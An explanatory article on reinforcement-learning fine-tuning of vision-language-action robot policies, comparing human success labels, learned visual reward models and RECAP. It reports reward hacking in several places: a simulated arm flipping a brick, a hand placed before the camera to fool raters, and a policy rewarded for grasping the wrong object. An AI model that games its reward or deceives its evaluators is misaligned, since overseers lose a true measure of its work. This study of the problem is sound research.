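# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of vision-language-action models and reward misspecification

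## Robot policies, rewards and the return of an old problem

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, meaning a mapping from what a robot observes to what it does. It is built around a pretrained vision-language model, takes camera images and a written instruction as input, and outputs motor commands. Developers first train a VLA by imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce movements recorded while people steered robots through tasks by remote control. Many developers now add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task on its own and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score, called the reward, is meant to represent what the developers want done. A reward is misspecified if it ranks some unwanted behaviour as high as the wanted behaviour, or higher, so that a robot can score well without doing what the developers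 intended.

### The parts of a VLA

The term "vision-language-action model" dates from July 2023, when Google announced the robot model RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains that the team took a large language model that could also process images and trained it to answer a prompt with a short string of numbers, which the robot converted into a gripper position, a rotation and a degree of opening. After the arm had moved a few inches, the model received a new camera image and produced the next string. A simple task could take dozens of these rounds. To collect training data, operators guided 13 robots through household tasks more than 130,000 times over 17 months. Pretraining on language and images let the model handle things that were missing from those recordings. When told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot carried the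 can to her photograph, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data.

Newer VLAs keep the pretrained backbone but generate movements differently. In *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find the field moving from discrete codes like RT-2's towards models that generate continuous movements directly. One such model is π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from Physical Intelligence, a company co-founded by former Google roboticists. It combines two networks. A vision-language backbone with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) processes two or three camera images and the instruction. An "action expert" with 300 million parameters uses the backbone's internal activations and the robot's joint angles to generate the next 50 motor commands at once, a block called an action chunk. At the top rate of 50 commands a second,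 a chunk covers one second of motion.

The action expert starts each chunk from random noise and turns it, in ten small steps, into a movement that resembles what a demonstrator might have done in that situation. This technique, flow matching, can represent a spread of possible movements, where a simpler network would output a single average. The model learns that spread from demonstrations. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of their own, covering 68 tasks and seven robot configurations, along with public data sets. They then fine-tuned the model for particular tasks on cleaner recordings, using 5 hours for the simplest and 100 or more for the hardest.

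They also tested how much the backbone contributes to following instructions by comparing π0 with a smaller model that had no vision-language pretraining. Over ten trials per task, π0 followed instructions markedly better. But the models differed in size as well as pretraining, and the researchers concede that they could not separate the two effects. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger successor with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter action expert. Before it generates a movement, this model also writes out the next sub-task, such as picking up the coffee cup.

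### Where imitation stalls

Imitation learning treats whatever the human did at each moment as the correct answer. This makes training simple and gets a robot surprisingly far. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of its newer model, *π*0.6* (2025), the limit is reliability, since demonstrations alone will readily get a robot to succeed half the time but very rarely every time.

The main cause is compounding errors. A robot folding a T-shirt closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left. The sleeve bunches up, leaving the shirt in a state that seldom appears in the demonstrations because the demonstrators grasped it properly. The policy has little training data for that state, so its next movement is worse, and the errors grow with each step. Black and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mixing two kinds of data. Their broad, lower-quality recordings contain slips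 and recoveries, while their clean recordings teach a fluent strategy. This helps with mistakes that people make, but the model may make different ones.

Imitation also limits a policy's speed, because the policy copies the pace of a person working a robot by remote control. More generally, Amin and colleagues state that an imitating policy can at best match its demonstrations.

A robot's own rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, are easy to collect and show what goes wrong, but imitation learning cannot make good use of them. As Physical Intelligence points out, a policy that copies its own past behaviour learns to repeat its mistakes. Operators can take over when the robot makes a mistake and record a correction, which supplies examples for the situations the policy actually gets into. But Amin and colleagues found such interventions disruptive, uneven in quality, and of little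 use for improving subtler aspects of performance such as overall speed. To learn from a mix of good and bad rollouts, the training procedure needs a signal that distinguishes them.

### Reward, return, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning supplies that signal. Four terms describe how, and Amin and colleagues' laundry task illustrates all of them. The robot must take a T-shirt from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it in the top right corner of a table within 200 seconds. A person then marks the rollout as a success or a failure, and this mark is called the success label.

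The reward is a number attached to each time step. In this task it is

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{at a successful end}, \quad -C_{\text{fail}} \ \text{at a failed end}, \quad -1 \ \text{at every other step},$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. Every step costs a little and failure costs a lot.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout that ends at step $T$:

$$R = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T.$$

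Folding a shirt in 5,000 steps gives a return of −5,000, and folding it in 4,000 gives −4,000, so the faster fold ranks higher. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

The value function is a model that predicts, from the current observation $o_t$, how much reward is still to come:

$$V(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\,].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the rollout might continue under the current policy. With the shirt flat and one sleeve folded in, the value might be −3,000, which corresponds to about a minute of work at 50 steps a second. A crumpled shirt has a lower value because more steps remain and failure is more likely.

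The advantage measures how much better an action $a_t$ turned out than the value function predicted. The usual estimate looks $N$ steps ahead:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N})\,] - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the robot spends 50 steps on the second sleeve and the value rises from −3,000 to −2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, because the robot got 100 steps closer to the end in 50 steps. If it instead bunches the cloth in those 50 steps and the value drops to −3,150, the advantage is −200. The advantage is therefore negative at the bad grasp itself, even when the rollout fails a minute later. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert an espresso machine's filter holder because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle much earlier.

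Both the value and the advantage are predictions about reward. If the person labeling success approves of the wrong thing, a perfectly accurate value function will predict that approval, and actions leading to it will have a positive advantage.

### When the reward and the task come apart

The laundry reward shows how easily a reward can omit part of the intended task. The success test requires a folded shirt in the right place within the time limit but does not mention the collar, so a shirt folded with its collar underneath passes. In a separate experiment with a single orange T-shirt, Amin and colleagues added the condition that the collar must face up. Because each step is penalized, a careless fold that finishes sooner also earns a higher return than a neat one if a rater would pass both. The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ has to be large because, if it were too small, giving up quickly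 would earn a higher return than succeeding slowly.

These are examples of reward misspecification, a flaw in the reward itself. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, occurs when a policy exploits such a flaw. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they attribute it to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A flawed reward can be harmless in training if the policy never finds the behaviour that exploits it. For the same reason, they argue, a slight misspecification can matter more as algorithms improve, since a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weak one would miss.

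A noisy reward is a milder problem than a misspecified one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for careless raters by assuming that 10% of their answers were random. If two ways of folding the shirt take equally long and really succeed 80% and 60% of the time, replacing one label in ten with a coin toss changes the recorded rates to 77% and 59%. The better method still has the higher recorded rate, and more data will make that clearer. But a rater who passes every collar-down shirt makes an error that depends on the robot's behaviour, and more labels from that rater won't correct it.

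Reward gaming is also distinct from goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns a wrong goal from a correct reward. If a blue basket stood beside the correct corner of the table in every training rollout, the policy might learn to put shirts next to the basket. If the basket were then moved, the shirts would end up in the wrong place, and the success test would correctly mark them as failures. Scoring the offending rollout distinguishes the two problems, because gaming earns a high reward, while a misgeneralised goal earns a low one once conditions change. The boundary depends somewhat on usage. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so on their broad definition the badly placed basket is a specification error too.

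### Two robots from 2017

The two best-known robot cases come from simulation and are older than VLAs. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Rewarding only the finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they gave partial credit: 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for a grasp and 1 for the stack, with smoothly varying amounts for getting nearer. In their published reward, a grasp counts when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that it can only be there if the arm is holding it.

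While working out these amounts, Popov and colleagues at one point computed the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward tracked the height of the brick's bottom face, which turning the brick upside down raises without the arm picking it up. Popov and colleagues found similar failures, including one in which the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. They corrected such errors as they found them, and their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

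Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, removed the need for a handwritten reward formula. In their method, a person watches pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A model learns a reward from these choices, and the policy trains against that model while the person continues to compare new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour.

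OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method, describes the failure. A robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the raters like a grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth, which fixed that particular case.

Christiano and colleagues' method already guarded against flawed reward models by asking raters for fresh comparisons throughout training. When they collected feedback only at the start, the reward model was flawed and policies trained on it behaved oddly. One Pong player avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept up endless volleys. Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences incorrectly, but the raters themselves mistook the hovering hand for a grasp. Fixing that error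 required changing what the raters could see.

A VLA trained only on demonstrations could not fail in either of these ways, because its training contained no reward to exploit. It might still copy a demonstrator's bad habit. Reinforcement learning brings back the risk that a policy learns behaviour that merely scores well. RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for its newer model, trains on human success labels, and other developers use learned reward models that score a rollout from camera images and the instruction.

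The starting point has changed since 2017, when both robots began with random movements. Popov and colleagues found that their arm could learn from a reward for stacking alone, with no partial credit, if it started practice from points along a successful attempt. A VLA that has learned from demonstrations is in a similar position, because it succeeds often enough to learn from a success-or-failure reward. Developers can therefore drop the kind of bonus that produced the flipped brick. They still need a person or a model to judge, from what is visible, whether the robot has folded the shirt properly, and that kind of judge accepted the hovering hand.

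## Where the reward comes from

The most direct source of reward is the human success label, which RECAP uses, but it requires a person to judge each rollout. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) ran reinforcement learning on a real arm for 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per rollout, so someone had to judge at least 86 rollouts for each task. With these labels, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 75%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 90%, over 20 trials each.

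A person beside the table can look behind the gripper, which the raters who accepted the hovering hand in 2017 could not do from their video clips. But the person's label records only the outcome they were asked to check, not how hard the arm pressed on the drawer or when a failed rollout went wrong.

A rule can replace the person wherever a program can measure success. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a few lines of code can test whether the drawer is open, with very little computation per rollout. Experimenters use this ground-truth reward as the control when they test other kinds of reward. On a real robot the rule has to work from sensors, and Lee and colleagues describe hand-written rewards as brittle and dependent on long trial and error. "Ground truth" refers only to the measurement, and the formula applied to it can still be wrong. For example, Popov and colleagues'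 arm flipped its brick even though the simulator recorded the brick's position perfectly.

One source of reward is a small success classifier, which needs neither a person at every rollout nor access to the true state. HIL-SERL, a system for training real robots in which a person can take over the arm during an attempt, uses such a classifier. Its developers collect camera images of a single task, some showing it done and some not, and train a network to tell them apart. During reinforcement learning, the network classifies current camera images as success or failure. The labelling takes modest effort but must be repeated for every task. The classifier also takes no instruction as input, so it has no explicit information about which object the robot was supposed to move. Whether it rejects the wrong cup depends on whether the wrong cup appeared among the failure images. Liang, Korkmaz and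 colleagues (2026) observe in *Robometer* that small per-task reward models tend to overfit to the visual features of their own setting.

### General visual rewards

A general learned visual reward takes both the instruction and the images as input, so one model can score any task described in words. Like a VLA, it is built on a pretrained vision-language model. Some earlier systems used such a model without further training and took the similarity between the image and the written goal as the reward. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li et al., 2026) cites work in which those rewards collapsed after minor visual changes.

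Fine-tuning a reward model on robot video helps, but most of that video shows successful attempts. *DenseReward* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation, because a reward model must also recognise failures. RoboReward, Robometer and Large Reward Models each address the shortage of failure examples differently.

RoboReward scores a finished rollout from 1 to 5, where 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 3 means good progress with a major requirement missed, and 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. Lee and colleagues took successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of about a million robot recordings, and turned some of them into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for its original instruction, partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf", and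 a failure for "clean the pot on the stove".

They added rollouts from RoboArena, where human evaluators had scored robot policies on real tasks. They fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on a total of 45,072 scored examples. Their rubric gives the lowest score to a robot that handled the wrong object.

Robometer outputs a reward for every frame. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including several collections with failed attempts. For a successful demonstration sampled at $T$ frames, the model learns to predict the progress value

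$$p_t = t/T$$

at frame $t$, so the halfway frame gets 0.5. It also learns to mark the frames at which the task is complete. Failed attempts have no obvious progress value, so the model learns from them by comparison: given one instruction and two videos, it predicts which video carries out the instruction better.

Some of these pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction also gets a progress target of zero. Still others combine a demonstration with a copy that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The trained model takes the instruction and eight frames from the video so far, and returns a progress value between 0 and 1 and an estimate of whether the task is complete.

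In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three models from the same 8-billion-parameter base model to compare kinds of output. A completion model answers yes or no. A progress model gives a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A contrastive model compares two frames and returns +1 if the later one is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further. All three learn from 11 evenly spaced frames per recording, on the assumption that later frames show more progress. The recordings are successful or demonstrative episodes from 24 data sources, so the progress labels include no failures.

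Equating progress with elapsed time removes the need to annotate frames, but it again rewards partial completion. Suppose a policy receives the predicted progress as its reward at every step and the rollout ends at success. Waiting for 100 steps at a progress value of 0.9 earns 90, while finishing in ten steps earns at most 10. The same incentive kept Popov and colleagues' arm holding its brick. *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* makes a related argument, that earlier progress models add intermediate rewards in a theoretically unsound way that often misguides the policy. It also criticises their reliance on a single camera view.

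Liang and colleagues list other limitations of Robometer. It does not detect contact forces or the firmness of a grasp until they have a visible effect. It may miss rare failures unlike anything in its training data, and it can miss a key event in a long task when it samples only a few frames. Its predictions also depend on how the instruction is worded. For the task "make coffee", predicted progress stalled or fell when the instruction was brief, and rose steadily when it spelled out the steps.

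Wu and colleagues measured 340 to 410 milliseconds for a progress or completion query, far too slow for every control step, so they queried the model every ten steps and reused the last value in between. The contrastive model, which writes out a short comparison first, took about seven seconds. All three projects started from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family of vision-language models, so they may share errors that a comparison among them would not reveal.

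### How accurate the scores are

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 rollouts whose scores a person had checked, using task descriptions absent from the training data. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter version had the lowest average error, 0.665 points on the five-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came close at 0.691, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, had an error of 0.906. Without the manufactured failures, the error of RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

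Individual scores can be badly wrong even when the average error is below one point. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which the gripper slid off the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout that ended with the toy monkey hanging above the towel. RoboReward's accuracy also varies, and its average error was 1.394 on one collection of two-armed tasks.

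Liang and colleagues report two measures on their own recordings, which none of the compared models had trained on. The first is whether predicted progress rises over time in successful videos. The second, Kendall's tau, measures how well the final rewards rank failed, middling and successful rollouts, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. Robometer's tau was 0.64 in their tables (0.66 in the text), compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the smaller and larger RoboReward models. Without ties, a tau of 0.64 would mean that about 82% of pairs were in the right order.

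A reward model can learn that rewards should rise during a successful video and still be poor at distinguishing success from failure. A version of Robometer trained on progress alone scored 0.93 on the rising-progress measure, almost the same as the full model's 0.94, but its tau was only 0.31. The full model scored successful rollouts only 0.32 higher than failed ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its tau dropped to 0.44 on a separate set of robot failures, and reached 0.80 only after further training on that kind of data.

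Wu and colleagues' progress model had an average error of 0.302, compared with 0.378 for the untrained starting model. But if the test frames are spread evenly over the 11 progress values, as the training frames are, a model that always answered 0.5 would have a lower error, about 0.27, and be useless as a reward. Their completion model was right 69.4% of the time, practically the same as the starting model's 69.2%.

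### What the policies gained

The table gives success rates before reinforcement learning and after training with each reward source. Lee et al. and Wu et al. used the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model, and Liang et al. used the smaller one.

| Experiment | Before | Person or simulator | RoboReward | Robometer | Large Reward Models (progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, toy monkey, real arm | 5% | 75% | 50% | – | – |
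| Lee and colleagues, drawer, real arm | 10% | 90% | 80% | – | – |
| Liang and colleagues, one-stage task, real arm | 20% | – | 55% | 85% | – |
| Liang and colleagues, two-stage task, real arm | 20% | – | 20% | 70% | – |
| Wu and colleagues, simulated tasks | 55.6% | 60.7% | 53.4% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

Learned visual rewards can clearly improve a robot's performance. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, RoboReward recovered much of the gain from human labels, whereas Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 reached only 10% on the monkey task and 45% on the drawer task. Each team's own reward model did best among the learned rewards in its own experiments, so the rankings are less reliable than the gains. The differences in simulation are also small. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward and evaluated it with five random seeds, whose results varied by about two points. Their results are therefore suggestive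 at most that RoboReward made the policy slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues also used their progress model without any online training. They collected 60 rollouts per task on real robots, scored them, duplicated the high-scoring ones, shortened or discarded others, and retrained the policy by imitation. Success rose on all four tasks, including from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer and from 8.3% to 88.3% for pulling out a tissue. When they scored the same rollouts with the untrained Qwen3-VL, success on the tissue task reached 95%, but drawer success fell to 18.3%, which shows that a poor reward can make a policy worse than it was before retraining.

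The result most relevant to specification gaming comes from Liang and colleagues' one-stage task. They started from π0 and used DSRL, an algorithm that keeps the VLA's weights fixed and learns which starting noise to feed into its action expert. The reward model supplied the reward and decided when the task was done, so a person only had to reset the scene. With Robometer as the reward model, the policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training.

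With RoboReward it stopped at 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its maximum score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. These false positives ended the rollout before the robot could go on to the right object, and rewarded the actions that had led to the wrong one. π0 sometimes moved the wrong object even before training, so the policy did not have to discover this behaviour. In the two-stage task, false successes also moved the robot on to the next stage too early, and the policy did not improve.

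This is direct evidence that a learned visual reward can reinforce wrong-object failures, but the comparison was not entirely even. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score finished rollouts, while Liang and colleagues also used its scores during rollouts. Liang and colleagues built the competing model themselves, and each result rests on 20 trials. They describe the false positives as frequent but don't report how the rate changed over training. The CriticHack experiment, discussed later, measures wrong-object failures as training proceeds.

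The written specification is also an unlikely cause of the failure. RoboReward's rubric gives a wrong-object rollout the lowest score, and its training data contains mismatched instructions. The misspecification lies in what the network learned from the rubric, so reading the rubric won't reveal it.

### Rewards from predicted video

A learned world model is a network that predicts what the cameras would show if the robot carried out a given sequence of actions. It lets developers train a policy on imagined rollouts, with no robot time and no labelling. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, trained a small one, with 138 million parameters, on recordings from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The policy proposes a chunk of actions, the world model generates the resulting frames, and the reward is

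$$R = -\sum_t \big[\lambda_1 L_1(\hat{o}_t, o_t) + \lambda_2\,\text{LPIPS}(\hat{o}_t, o_t)\big].$$

$\hat{o}_t$ is a predicted frame and $o_t$ is the matching demonstration frame. $L_1$ measures the difference between their pixels, LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, and the $\lambda$ terms are weights. The closer the predicted video is to the demonstration, the higher the reward. In the version that worked best, Li and colleagues also passed the demonstrator's actions through the world model, so that its image flaws affected both videos alike.

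After 400 training iterations, average success rose from 86.6% to 91.1% (also reported as 91.3% in the text). Directly rewarding similarity to the demonstrator's actions, without predicted video, raised success by only 1.1 points.

This reward does not test whether the robot completed the task. It is in effect a form of imitation, so a good solution that looks different from the demonstration scores badly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations still limits the policy. A near miss can score well if it differs from a success in few pixels, as when a gripper closes just short of a small handle. But staying close to a demonstration leaves little room for more inventive kinds of gaming.

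The policy could also exploit errors in the world model by finding actions that produce a convincing video but would fail in reality. Li and colleagues measured success on LIBERO itself and the gains carried over, so such exploitation did not dominate in a run of 400 iterations. But they tested the world model's predictions on action sequences already in the LIBERO recordings, so those tests don't show how accurate it is for the unusual actions that a longer run might produce.

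### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence

The same difficulty applies to every learned reward. Write $r(\tau)$ for the reward that a rollout $\tau$ deserves and $\hat{r}(\tau)$ for the reward that the model gives it. A test set measures the gap between them on a fixed collection of rollouts. Reinforcement learning changes the policy $\pi$ to raise the average of $\hat{r}$ over the policy's own rollouts, and that average has two parts:

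$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\hat{r}(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\hat{r}(\tau) - r(\tau)].$$

The update rule receives only the total, so training can raise it either by improving task performance, which increases the first part, or by moving towards rollouts that the model scores too highly, which increases the second.

Suppose a reward model is tested on 1,000 rollouts, and the robot picks up the wrong object in 20 of them. If the model passes all 20 and judges the rest correctly, its accuracy is 98%. Suppose a policy is then trained against this model in a scene where the wrong object is easier to grasp. Picking up either object earns full reward, but the policy succeeds more often with the wrong one, so training makes it choose that object more often. Once the policy picks up the wrong object in half its rollouts, the same reward model is wrong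 half the time.

Lee and colleagues offer evidence on the other side. In simulation, they measured a reward model's error on held-out rollouts at several stages of its training, and did the same for the untrained starting model. They then ran reinforcement learning to convergence against each version on three tasks. Accuracy correlated strongly with the final policy's performance (r = 0.83). The real-robot results were consistent with this, since RoboReward beat Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 both on the test set and as a reward.

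Test accuracy is therefore useful for discarding bad reward models. But the simulated comparison ranges from an untrained model to a well-trained one, and a bad model is likely to be bad on any rollouts. Choosing between two good models by test accuracy is harder. RoboReward's larger version clearly beat the smaller one on Lee and colleagues' test set, but the smaller one was slightly ahead on Liang and colleagues' recordings.

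Wu and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and compared the models' outputs with the simulator's true state on 80 rollouts, some collected before reinforcement learning and the rest after. For each set, they measured the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. After training, this probability rose from 0.660 to 0.795 for the completion model and from 0.874 to 0.950 for the progress model. It barely changed for the contrastive model.

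Accuracy improved in this case. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the trained policy reaching successful and nearly finished states more often, where the models agreed better with the simulator. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with RoboReward, training reinforced the rollouts that RoboReward misjudged, which would lower accuracy. A test set collected before training cannot show which will happen, because it contains none of the rollouts that the trained policy will produce.

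## RECAP: from a success label to an improved policy

Physical Intelligence trained π\*0.6 with RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), a method in which a person judges each finished rollout and a value function then assigns credit or blame to its movements. RECAP does not use a learned visual reward. The peer-reviewed account is *π\*₀.₆* by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), published at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. The appendices of the 2025 preprint give many of the numerical settings.

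### One round of training

Before it specialises in any task, the model goes through a version of the procedure on demonstrations alone. Amin and colleagues train a value function on tens of thousands of hours of recordings from many tasks and several kinds of robot. They then train the policy on the same recordings, with a tag on each action that shows whether its advantage was high. For each target task they fine-tune a separate copy on demonstrations of that task, with the tag fixed at positive. This gives them a policy that succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. After that they run one or more rounds of the following steps:

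1. Robots attempt the task with the current policy. An operator watches some of the rollouts and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
2. People label each rollout as a success or a failure.
3. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far, including the demonstrations.
4. The value function gives each recorded action an advantage, and a threshold turns the advantage into a positive or negative tag.
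5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the tags as part of its input.

The robots then run the new policy with the tag set to positive.

Both networks start each round from their pretrained versions, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoided drift over several rounds. A round took about 200 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours on average, with a range of 20 to 520. The value function only scores recordings after a rollout, so the policy cannot respond to it while controlling the robot.

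### From the label to a value

Raters assess each rollout against criteria specific to the task, such as the quality and placement of a fold, or the damage to a box and the stability of the stack it sits on. The team then combines these judgements into a single label of success or failure. Each task also has a time limit.

The reward is the same as in the laundry example: 0 at the end of a successful episode, a large negative constant at the end of a failed one, and −1 at every other step. Amin and colleagues use this formula for every task, so anything specific to the espresso or cardboard task has to come from the raters and the time limit.

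For each frame of a recorded rollout, the value function is trained to predict the return that followed. In a successful rollout this is minus the number of remaining steps, and in a failed one it is a large negative number. Tasks differ greatly in length, so RECAP scales the values by the length of each task's longest episode, which puts them all between −1 and 0.

The value function has the same design as the policy but a smaller vision-language backbone, with 670 million parameters. It takes in the same instruction. Its output is a probability for each of 201 bins that together cover the range of possible returns. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains the actual return, and the value is the average over the bins:

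$$V(o_t,\ell)=\sum_{b} p(b \mid o_t,\ell)\,v(b),$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $v(b)$ is the return that bin $b$ represents. A spread of probabilities can describe a situation with two very different endings. Suppose a half-folded shirt leads to a success worth −0.30 in seven rollouts out of ten and to a failure worth −1 in the other three. The bins around −0.30 and −1 then hold 70% and 30% of the probability, and the value is −0.51.

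This is called a Monte Carlo estimate because it averages complete recorded outcomes. The main alternative, temporal-difference learning, trains each prediction partly on the network's own later predictions. Amin and colleagues accept that their estimate can be worse than a temporal-difference estimate, but found it simple and highly reliable. It also has a safety benefit that they don't discuss. Every training target traces back to a label that a person gave, so an error in one prediction can't become the target for another.

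The value still depends on whose behaviour is in the data. It describes what tends to follow from a situation when the demonstrators, operators and earlier policies act as they did, in the proportions found in the data.

In two examples, the value function locates mistakes within rollouts that have only a single success or failure label. In a laundry rollout that eventually succeeded, the advantage turned negative when the robot's left arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt. In a failed attempt to take a water filter out of a fridge, it turned negative when the robot tipped the filter over. The examples are hand-picked, and Amin and colleagues give no error rate for the value function.

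### From the value to a tag

During fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues compute the advantage over 50 steps, which is one second of motion. The following numbers are invented for illustration. The longest episode for a task is 10,000 steps, so 50 steps cost 0.005 on the normalised scale. In that second the robot folds in a sleeve, and the value moves from −0.40 to −0.38. The advantage is

$$A = -0.005 - 0.38 + 0.40 = +0.015.$$

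If every continuation succeeds, this means the predicted time to completion fell from 4,000 steps to 3,800 while only 50 steps passed, a gain of 150 steps. If the value had risen only to −0.398, the advantage would have been −0.003, because the robot would have taken 50 steps to make 20 steps' worth of progress.

Pretraining uses a cruder version, which subtracts the value from the return over the rest of the episode. This is noisier but needs only one run of the value function per example.

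The tag is positive only if the advantage exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_\ell$ that the team sets for each task, so a positive advantage may not be enough. For pretraining, the conference version of the paper puts the threshold at the 30th percentile of the predicted values for the task, but the preprint's appendix puts it at the level that about 30% of the demonstration data exceeds. For fine-tuning, according to the appendix, the team generally chose a threshold that about 40% of each round's rollout data would pass. For T-shirts and shorts, they raised it so that only about 10% passed, because training on good demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy.

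The tag is therefore relative, so if every rollout in a batch were poor, about 40% of the data would still count as positive. If nearly every rollout succeeds, as with the T-shirts, the actions that pass a 10% threshold will mostly be those that save time. Amin and colleagues describe the threshold, the bins and the treatment of corrections as practical choices that worked well, and say more systematic tests of each would be valuable.

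### Training on good and bad actions together

The tag is the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It comes after the sub-task that the model writes out and before the movement, so it can change how the robot moves but not which sub-task the model chooses.

The policy then trains by imitation, with the tag as one extra input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t,\ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t,o_t,\ell)\big].$$

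Here $I_t$ is the tag, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action without a tag, and the second trains it to do so with one. In practice Amin and colleagues leave the tag out of 30% of the training examples, which lets one network learn both. The action expert in π\*0.6 generates movements by flow matching, which makes it hard to compute how probable a given movement was. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms need that probability, but tagging doesn't.

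Setting the tag to positive at run time then works as a filter. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, here the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action passes the threshold is proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o,\ell)},$$

so actions that pass often become more common under the positive tag. As an invented example, suppose people and earlier policies grasped a shirt by the shoulder in 30% of recordings and by the hem in 70%. If 80% of the shoulder grasps and 20% of the hem grasps passed the threshold, a policy with the positive tag should grasp the shoulder about 63% of the time.

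In theory, such a policy scores at least as well as the reference policy, a result closely related to the optimum under a KL penalty. But the score is the recorded reward, so the theorem holds even if the labels reward the wrong thing.

The team can also amplify the tag's effect by comparing the network's outputs with and without it and shifting the output further in the direction of the difference. The appendix recommends moderate settings because high ones pushed the movements to the edge of what the model had learned, which could make the robot overly aggressive. The team therefore relied mainly on the threshold.

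### What happens when a rater misses a defect

One labelling mistake can give thousands of frames the wrong target. With the same invented numbers, suppose the robot smooths out a shirt with the collar facing down, folds it neatly and finishes 3,800 steps after the smoothing. If the rater notices the collar and fails the rollout, every frame gets a target near −1. If the rater passes the rollout, the frame after the smoothing gets a target of −0.38, and the targets of later frames climb to 0.

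The value function trains on those targets and learns to predict that a flat shirt with its collar down is 3,800 steps from success. The smoothing movement raised the value from −0.40 to −0.38, so its advantage is +0.015 and it may get the positive tag. If raters always failed such shirts, the value after the movement would be −1 and the advantage would be −0.605. Because of the wrong label, the policy learns to produce this movement under the positive tag. The next batch then contains more collar-down shirts, and if raters pass those too, the procedure cannot correct the mistake.

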